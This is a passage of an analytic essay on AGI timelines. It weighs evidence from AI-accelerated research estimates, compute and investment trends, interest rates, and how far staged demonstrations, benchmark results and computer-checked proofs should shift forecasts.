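The SAR that the group expects in 2027 would automate only one kind of work, so it wouldn't be general AI. The group separately gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Such AI would meet even a strict definition of AGI limited to mental work. LEAP's experts, answering in the spring about a somewhat different standard, implied only about a 20% chance by 2039.

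Other forecasters also changed their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. The forecasters who changed their minds did so largely in response to METR's report, so their new estimates shouldn't count as additional evidence for it.

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was before 2029. This meant that "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were still only 20.5% and 18%. METR's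 estimate for Anthropic doesn't settle this question, because it describes a smaller speed-up at one company in a single year.

### What could slow the loop down

#### Computing power

In Cotra's formula, more labour can make up for limited computing power, however extreme the imbalance. This may overstate what extra labour can achieve. If a company has only enough computing power for a hundred large experiments a month, a million AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully but couldn't run more of them.

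One reply to this objection is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A commentary on the 2027 scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithms. It calculates that if algorithms improved ten times faster and computing power grew no faster, AI overall would progress about five times faster. But this assumes that researchers can achieve the tenfold speedup without running far more experiments, which is the point in dispute.

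*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity remains. A doubling without faster growth in training runs suggests that computing power has not stopped the loop yet, though it is weak evidence about whether a company could go ten times faster.

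#### The work that people still do

METR also reports that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. If people still have to do 10% of the original work at their old speed, research can be at most ten times as productive. At 1%, the limit is a hundred times. The limit therefore depends heavily on the last few per cent of the work, and SAR requires AI to do all of the work.

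This can delay SAR for a long time and then allow it to arrive suddenly. Progress on the last tasks would barely increase coding speed, but automating them would lift the limit on everything else. Research taste is probably one of those tasks. In the typical simulated future that passed the filter, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. METR rated newer models' test designs as borderline, which only modestly supports that result.

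#### Harder ideas

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Cotra notes that faster progress uses these up sooner, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to sustain the new pace. If the pace of progress doubles this year, it could then accelerate further or slow down again.

A single technical advance could also raise the pace for a while. Reasoning models, for example, were the main cause of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April. If the feedback argument is right, Anthropic's progress should keep getting faster through 2027. The record since October 2025 covers too few models to tell whether the rate of progress is still rising or has settled at a new level.

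### How good the measurements are

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that the developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, even though they felt it was making them faster. That result no longer applies to current tools. A 2026 follow-up found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

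Surveys at AI companies have produced much larger numbers. Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026. By October, in informal emoji polls, they put it at about 12 times for the best internal model. The spring essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast. METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

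Kokotajlo's group replies that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the reported gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff had always overstated the gain threefold, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold. This is a fair point, but the bias may well have grown too, as staff came to expect more from the tools. METR's estimate of a doubling doesn't depend on how fast people feel they work. Among the SAR forecasts, the one that extends self-reported gains gives the latest date, so removing it would not make the others any later.

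A different weakness of benchmark scores is that they depend on how easy the tasks are to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's usual tasks, but only a half to a third as long on randomly selected internal work at AI companies as on METR's tasks. A company's models could therefore improve quickly on an index of checkable tasks but much more slowly at choosing research directions. Redwood Research doesn't think the gap between METR's tasks and internal work is currently growing fast, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on these measures.

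Most of the evidence also comes from one company. OpenAI's report on its AI "research intern" is the company's own account. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold when it included other developers' models, so the choice of data matters a lot. If AI still caused 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold. Under the simple assumptions above, staff would have to be just under three times as productive to achieve that, compared with almost seven times for METR's main estimate.

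## Investment and revenue as cause and as evidence

AI can speed up AI research only if somebody pays for the chips, and companies are now paying more than ever. Their spending will probably bring general AI several years sooner, but it has much less effect on whether general AI arrives at all. The spending is weaker evidence about the date than its size suggests, because companies would have good reasons to spend heavily even if general AI were decades away.

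### What the money buys

Most of the money passes through a few cloud companies, which build data centres for their own AI and rent computing power to others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into capital spending (long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

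Companies use the chips to train larger models, run experiments and serve customers. Only training and experiments directly bring general AI nearer, though customers help pay for both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows 5 times a year. Our World in Data gives a rate of 4.3 times a year since 2010 for a broader set of notable models. In its data, the largest training run with an estimate produced GPT-6 Astra and used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so the recent growth rate is less certain than the long-run one.

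More computing power also helps experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the computing power for experiments makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast with the same staff.

The AI companies' computing bills have grown even faster than the cloud companies' spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

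### What could slow the growth

#### Chips and time

Anthropic and OpenAI can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only while others use most of that supply. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how fast manufacturers make chips.

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must eventually slow to match it.

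Training runs also can't keep getting longer. They have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months in about 2027, beyond which extra time probably isn't worth it. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

| Situation | Yearly growth in training computing power | Time until runs are 100 times larger |
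|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 3.6 years |
| Growth also slows to the rate of chip sales | 2.5 times | 5 years |

A hundredfold increase could therefore take two years longer than the recent trend suggests, even if investment doesn't crash. Developers could avoid some of the delay by using more chips at once or by spreading a run across several sites.

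They are also getting more work out of each chip. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than raw computing power, which grew only 2.6 times. Yet demand is growing even faster. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that the amount of text customers want models to process is rising much faster than the supply of computing power. A company short of chips has to choose between serving paying customers and doing research that may bring in revenue later.

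#### Power and buildings

Microsoft has already had to delay some spending, cutting its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other firms delivered data centre capacity late, even though its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

The growth in chip sales is hard to reconcile with forecasts of how much electricity data centres will be able to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the LEAP panel's forecasts from late 2025 for data centres that need at least 100 megawatts. The median expert expected their total capacity to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, or about 17% a year. Computing power that grew 2.5 times a year over those six years would become about 240 times as large. Power capacity would be only 2.6 times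 as large, so each gigawatt would have to support nearly a hundred times as much AI computing.

More efficient chips could provide part of that, and data centres could switch from other work to AI, but a hundredfold gain in six years is still a lot to expect. Either the experts have badly underestimated construction, or the growth in chip sales will slow well before 2030.

#### Finance

The cloud companies used to pay for their data centres easily from their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, all five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total except Microsoft spent more on capital than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier.

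金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流* (2026), a Chinese article on a study by S&P Global, reports that capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will use up all the cash from their operations in the 2026 to 2028 financial years. This greatly weakens S&P Global's earlier argument that the AI boom was safer than the internet bubble because companies were paying for it with their own cash rather than debt.

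The same study forecasts that the five companies will spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown in spending growth. If the four largest spenders kept tripling their spending every two years, they alone would spend about $14.5 trillion over that period. The forecast fits growth of only about 20% a year. It may be too low, since it was $5.3 trillion as recently as August. Still, anyone who extends the recent growth in computing power to 2030 is assuming much more spending than these analysts expect.

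### What a slump would do to the forecast

Suppose the boom lasts through 2030, and that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not already, is 12% from 2027 to 2030 and 3% after that. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2100 is 93%.

Suppose that investment slumps at the start of 2027 and the hazard is 3% from then on. The chance of AGI by 2030 is about 11%, but the chance by 2100 is about 90%. The slump moves the even-odds date from 2036 to 2049 but lowers the chance that AGI arrives this century by only three percentage points.

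This result depends mostly on the assumption that the yearly chance of AGI stays at 3% after 2030. Under that assumption, even seventy years without AGI would not lower the chance of it arriving the next year. There are two reasons to doubt the assumption, and they have different implications for how much the boom matters.

Opportunities may fade because researchers could leave the field, chipmakers could turn to other products, or governments could use the quiet years to restrict AI. The table represents this with a hazard that starts at 3% after the boom, or in 2027 if there is a slump, and falls by a twentieth each year.

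The other is that no method may ever work. In the table, a forecaster gives this a 20% chance. If some method does work, the hazard is 15% a year during the boom and 3.75% otherwise, so the overall chance for 2027 is still 12% with the boom and 3% without it.

| Assumption | By 2030, boom | By 2030, slump | By 2100, boom | By 2100, slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3% | 40% | 11% | 93% | 90% |
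| Opportunities fade | 40% | 11% | 67% | 45% |
| No method may ever work | 38% | 11% | 77% | 75% |

The investment boom hardly changes the chance that general AI arrives if the worry is that no method exists, because more spending can't find a method that isn't there. It raises the chance by 22 points if the worry is that opportunities fade, because the boom may be the best opportunity anyone will get. The forecasts for 2030 are almost the same in all three rows, so what happens before then will do little to show which row is right.

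A permanent slump seems less likely than a temporary one, because research resumed after every earlier AI winter. If a slump cut the annual chance of AGI to 1% for fifteen years and it then returned to 3%, the chance of AGI by 2100 would be 86%. So it is reasonable to conclude that money mainly affects when AGI arrives, but this depends on research recovering within a few decades.

### Is the spending a forecast?

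Sarma and colleagues call the investment a "market weight signal", because people who risk their own money have more reason to be careful than people who only make predictions. They also compare it with the far cheaper Cyc project of the 1980s, but this adds little to the argument because Cyc was one software project and the investment is a whole industry's spending on buildings and chips.

One objection to treating investment as evidence is that spending and predictions support each other, and another is that firms spend out of fear of rivals. A third is that the largest technology firms have enormous sums to invest and few alternatives that look as attractive, so the size of their spending may reflect the structure of the market.

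Despite this, they rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, meaning that it is consistent and independent, not that it predicts dates accurately. It is hard to see how it can be independent if the same companies make the forecasts and spend the money.

#### Who spends and who predicts

The companies that spend the most and those that make the boldest predictions overlap only partly. Amazon plans the largest capital spending of 2026, at $220 billion. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Google reported their third-quarter results. Amazon instead told investors that its cloud business could have a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Anthropic, which has made some of the boldest predictions, is spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year.

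This partly answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the spending less relevant to general AI. About 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure goes into servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. That investment pays off if customers want a great deal of AI in the early 2030s, and AI could be very useful to them without being able to do most human mental work. An executive who privately expects AGI might avoid the subject in front of investors, but then the spending would look the same whether or not the executive expected AGI.

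#### How fear of a rival can justify spending

Fear of losing to a rival can justify huge spending even for a company that thinks AGI is unlikely. Imagine a company that would lose $3 trillion in value if a rival built AGI first, and that could avoid the loss by spending $200 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in the period it covers is above about 7%. A company that thinks the chance is 10% would make the same decision as one that thinks it is 90%, so the investment would show that the company doesn't consider AGI absurd, but very little else about its forecast.

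The likelihood ratio determines how much this evidence should change a forecast. Suppose that companies would be 90% likely to spend this much if AGI were coming by 2039, and 60% likely if it were not, because of ordinary demand and rivalry. The ratio is then 1.5, so someone who starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, about what LEAP's experts implied in spring 2026, should move to 27%. That increase is real but modest for the largest investment in the history of computing. A forecaster who has already accounted for other signs of the companies' confidence should move less.

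### Forecasting from revenue

Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence than investment, because it comes from customers who presumably find the product useful. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast an automated coder, its milestone for the automation of programming.

The group starts by comparing the revenue of the leading AI developer with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

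future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an automated coder. The formula converts this into an ECI score, and their model of AI progress gives the date on which AI should reach that score. Because the formula predicts revenue from capability instead of time, a slowdown in data centre construction, or a speed-up from AI doing AI research, automatically changes the revenue forecast.

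Fast growth makes the guess about the revenue threshold less important, though it sounds like the weakest part of the method. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects a slowdown soon, so its median estimate for current growth is 5 to 7 times a year. At 6 times a year, a threefold mistake in the threshold changes the date by only about seven months. If growth fell to 3 times a year, the same mistake would change it by a year, and every threshold would take longer to reach.

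Revenue depends on more than capability. A company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its chips or by raising its margins, and the group acknowledges that its formula includes neither. The relationship might also not be exponential, and it can't stay exponential for long at the old rate. A company that earned $50 billion a year and grew tenfold every year would be earning more than the world's current economic output in about three and a half years. Before then, either AI would have transformed the economy or the trend would have broken, and we can't tell which from the past relationship between revenue and test scores.

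The group gives coding speed-ups more weight than revenue, because it is easier to say how large a speed-up an automated coder would provide. It is somewhat encouraged that speed-ups, revenue and time horizons produced similar dates in August. However, the same three people chose the numbers for all of them, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The dates also remained very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues each gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true date. Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030, but Halstead's ended in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070.

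#### What revenue shows about generality

High revenue doesn't require general ability. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers who cost an average of $50,000 a year, or $1.5 trillion in total. A company whose AI could replace them all, and which charged a fifth of what they cost, would have $300 billion in annual revenue even if its AI could do no other job. OpenAI and Microsoft were therefore mistaken to define AGI in their old agreement by profits of about $100 billion.

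The sources of the revenue would be more informative than the total. Large sales to hospitals, law firms, schools and factories, for work that is hard to check, would be good evidence that AI can do many kinds of job, whereas the same total from software companies would mainly show that AI is good at software.

Cloud revenue is even harder to interpret. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48%, according to Chittum. But some of the customers are AI companies. When an AI company rents chips with investors' money, the cloud provider records the payment as revenue, even if nobody has yet bought the AI company's product. Part of the growth in cloud revenue is therefore money already counted as investment, and a forecaster shouldn't count it twice.

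### What interest rates and share prices imply

Bond markets offer a forecast from people who mostly have no AI to sell. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), named after the efficient-market hypothesis that prices reflect what investors know, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that an expectation of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings in either case. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

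r ≈ ρ + θg + d

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth in what they consume, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years.

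The prospect of faster growth from AI raises real interest rates much more when investors are confident in it. Suppose that ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of catastrophe. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is about 3%. If investors become sure that AI will raise growth to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. But if they see only a 10% chance of this, the rate rises to just 3.8%, a change that government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole don't consider an economic transformation likely, but investors could still see a one-in-ten chance of it.

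Andrews and Farboodi tried to avoid this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks, whereas growing expectations of transformative AI should raise them. In their model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy of near-limitless plenty were less likely.

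This doesn't show that investors were unimpressed by AI. Traders had known for months that new models were coming, so a release should move prices only if the model was better or worse than they expected. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news affects bond yields every week.

Investment in AI has since made interest rates harder to interpret. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money. A rise in rates in 2026 or 2027 might mean that investors expect AGI, or only that companies are borrowing to build data centres. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's test therefore works better when rates are low than when they are high.

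Share prices are even harder to interpret. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A day earlier, Alphabet's shares had fallen almost 13%. One of investors' several worries about Alphabet was that AI would take business from Google's search engine. Better AI can thus lower a leading AI company's share price. Even if investors were certain that AGI was coming, they might expect competition to pass most of the benefits on to customers, or governments to tax the profits heavily.

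LEAP's forecasts of company values also show no sign that panellists expect a transformation. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about the value per employee of top AI companies. The median expert expected it to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and to $32 million by 2040. The rise to 2030 is only about 7% a year, and some panellists attributed existing valuations to a bubble. These forecasts fit a conditional date for AGI around 2050 much better than one before 2030.

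### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI progress influence how much money is invested, so they can partly make themselves come true. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate, now usually given as every two years. It began as a description of past progress and became a plan. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep up that pace.

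Moore's law worked by coordinating companies that depended on each other. A new generation of chips needs new manufacturing machines, materials and designs at about the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others. The US Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so each company could invest assuming the others would be ready too.

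Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Suppliers can rely on such commitments to build factories and power plants, which similarly makes the forecast of rapid growth in AI computing power more likely to come true.

Moore's law is a poor model for AGI itself, though. Chipmakers had an exact target and usually some idea of how to reach the next step. AI companies can agree to have a certain number of chips running by 2028, but they can't schedule the discovery of how to make a system learn continuously. A shared forecast can therefore help companies get the computing power on time, while the ideas they need may still be missing.

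If companies build data centres because they believe a prediction of AGI by 2030, that investment isn't independent evidence for the prediction.

Forecasts can also make themselves less likely to come true. A prediction of imminent AGI may alarm governments into restricting development. It may also set expectations that no product can meet, which could start a bust while AI is still improving quickly. Suppose a company borrows on the promise that revenue will triple, and revenue only doubles. That is fast growth by ordinary standards, but the company may be unable to pay for the next data centre. Lenders then charge more, developers train smaller models than they had planned, and revenue grows even more slowly, which seems to confirm critics' doubts about the forecast.

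The cloud companies are more exposed to this than they were two years ago, because they now need outside money to keep up their plans. They have made long-term commitments to pay for much of their equipment, which may delay a slump but would also make it more painful. Existing chips would keep working and might become cheaper to rent, which would help university researchers, but total capacity would grow more slowly. If the world's AI computing capacity stopped growing for three years instead of growing 3.3-fold each year, it would be at about one thirty-sixth of the level that the trend predicts.

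A forecaster who gives a one-in-three chance to a slump from 2027 can take a weighted average of the two paths in the steady-hazard example. The chance of AGI by 2030 then falls from 40% to about 30%, while the chance by 2100 falls only from 93% to 92%. Even these drops may overstate the effect of funding, because a slump is more likely if AI turns out to be harder to improve than companies expected. In that case AGI would have come later even without the slump, and the slump would be partly a result of the slow progress.

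## How far a product demonstration should move a forecast

A company's demonstration should barely change a forecast of general AI if the company chose its best attempt and did not report its failures. The same feat can change the forecast a great deal if the company announced the attempt beforehand or if anyone can check the result. Most people first see new AI systems in company demonstrations, and several of the best-known demonstrations left out information viewers needed.

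### One try or the best of twenty

Suppose a new system is either weak, succeeding at a task on 10% of tries, or strong, succeeding on 90%. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance it is strong. The company announces a single try in advance and makes it in public, and the system succeeds. A strong system is nine times as likely to succeed as a weak one, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds of 30 to 70 by 9 gives 270 to 70, so the forecaster should now be 79% sure that the system is strong.

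If the company instead makes 20 tries in private and publishes a video of the best one, a strong system is practically certain to succeed at least once. But a weak system has only a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of failing all 20 times, so it also produces a success to publish 88% of the time. The ratio is 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, and the forecaster's belief should rise from 30% to only 33%, even if the two videos look identical.

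The announced try is informative because it could have failed publicly, and a failure would have cut the forecaster's belief to under 5%. Viewers usually don't know how many tries a company made. If one try and twenty tries seem equally likely, and the company would have published nothing after failing, a published success multiplies the odds by only about 1.9 and raises the belief to 45%. A full record is much better evidence than any single success. In this example each success multiplies the odds by 9 and each failure divides them by 9, so even 12 successes and 8 failures would multiply them by more than 6,000.

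A demonstration should move a forecast of AGI less than it moves the forecaster's belief about the system. A forecaster might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 40% if the system is strong and 20% if it is weak. With a 30% chance that the system is strong, the forecast starts at 26%. The announced try raises it to 36%, and the selected video raises it to just under 27%. If the task has little to do with general AI, the forecast will be almost the same whether the system is strong or weak, so even a flawless demonstration shouldn't move it much.

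### Films of products that did not exist yet

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters. The opening text said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that "Tesla drives itself". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand and that drivers had taken over during test runs, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. A test car had also hit a fence while trying to park itself.

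Elluswamy said the video portrayed "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy. Musk had reportedly told staff much the same, but The Drive points out that the video's text used the present tense. The US Justice Department began a criminal investigation into Tesla's self-driving claims in 2021. When the testimony became public in January 2023, more than six years after the video, Tesla still stated on its website that its driver-assistance features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

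Google's video of December 2023 seemed to show its new model, Gemini, chatting with someone about what it could see and hear. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google had given Gemini still images and typed prompts. In one scene Gemini appears to work out from a squeak that a toy duck is made of rubber, but Google's staff had typed in that the duck squeaked. In another it appears to invent a geography game, though staff had written the rules and supplied examples of right and wrong answers. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had sped up the responses, and disclosed the rest in a blog post published at the same time.

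Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real, according to Fortune (2023). That defence doesn't help viewers judge what the system can do, since following a ball in live video is much harder than locating it from a few stills and a written hint. The BBC judged Gemini's real capabilities very similar to those of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

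Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, said the video illustrated what products built with it "could look like" (The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023)). Tesla defended its video in almost the same way. If that defence is right, both videos were closer to promises than to measurements, and a forecaster should judge each by how well the company behind it keeps its promises.

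Heavy editing can even be evidence that a system is weak, because a company that could show the task live would often prefer to. If companies with weak systems release heavily edited videos 90% of the time and those with strong systems do so only 30% of the time, the ratio is one-third, and a 30% belief that the system is strong should fall to about 13%. But companies also cut videos to keep them short, so the two release rates should be much closer for minor edits.

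### Test scores and who controls the test

A company can influence a benchmark or choose which model takes it, even though a score looks more objective than a video. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best was 2.0%. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed OpenAI's funding only when o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later added that OpenAI owned the 300 main problems and could see their solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still being finalised. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems and, according to a complaint described by The Decoder, didn't know of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI promised to disclose such arrangements from the outset in future.

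The possibility that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions makes the score weaker evidence, though access alone doesn't show that it did. Suppose a weak model has a 2% chance of reaching 25% without leaked solutions and a strong model has a 60% chance, so the score is 30 times as likely from a strong model. If there is also a 10% chance that solutions leaked into the training data, and a leak guarantees the score, that ratio drops to about 5. A forecaster who initially gave a 30% chance that the model was strong should then raise it to 70% instead of 93%. Keeping some solutions secret from every developer is an easy way to recover most of the difference.

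A different problem arose in April 2025, when Meta advertised a high rating for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. On this public leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rated model ranked second, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was a variant optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement did call it an "experimental chat version", as quoted by Willison. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

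By then LMArena had published more than 2,000 of the match-ups and said it was updating its rules. The Decoder (2025) reports that the tuned model had consistently written longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. Its rating measured how much voters liked it, so a forecaster who took the rating as a measurement of Llama 4's general ability would have been wrong about both which model was rated and what the rating measured.

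### Old answers to "open" problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers (Fortune, 2025). Weil deleted the post.

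The misunderstanding was about the word "open". In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the label on Bloom's site roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. GPT-5 had usefully found solutions that experts had missed, but this was evidence that it could search the literature, not that it could produce new mathematics.

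The same difficulty arose in later tests. In one large trial, the AI system dealt with 13 of 700 Erdős problems labelled "open", but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature and only five solutions seemed new. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for another Erdős problem in January 2026, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the problem had appeared in a 2012 exam for choosing China's olympiad team.

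### Proofs that a computer has checked

The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence because nobody has to trust the company that announces them. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects every supposed proof of a false theorem, however many times the company tries. The company can still make a weak system look strong by choosing which results to show.

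Readers still have to make sure the checked theorem is the one they care about. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, passed all four. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, Rubinstein had compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A second, independently written kernel also found no errors,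 and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

Even so, a true theorem doesn't show how often a system fails or what its successes cost. OpenAI's October 2026 release is unusually informative because it includes the number of problems attempted. The company reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen, so the unchecked ones still warrant ordinary caution.

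Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result is nearly eleven times as high, or about $1,000 to $11,000. In August, OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten other problems at roughly $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many problems it had paid to attempt but not solved. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge didn't disclose the computing used.

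### Doing it once and doing it reliably

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To measure how often models succeed, they picked 68 open Erdős problems before testing any model and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. The table includes the original attempts.

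| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved two problems reliably, three inconsistently and almost none of the others, so no single success rate describes its performance well. A video of Astra solving problem 74 would correctly suggest that it could do so again, but would be a very poor guide to whether it could solve the next problem on the list. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

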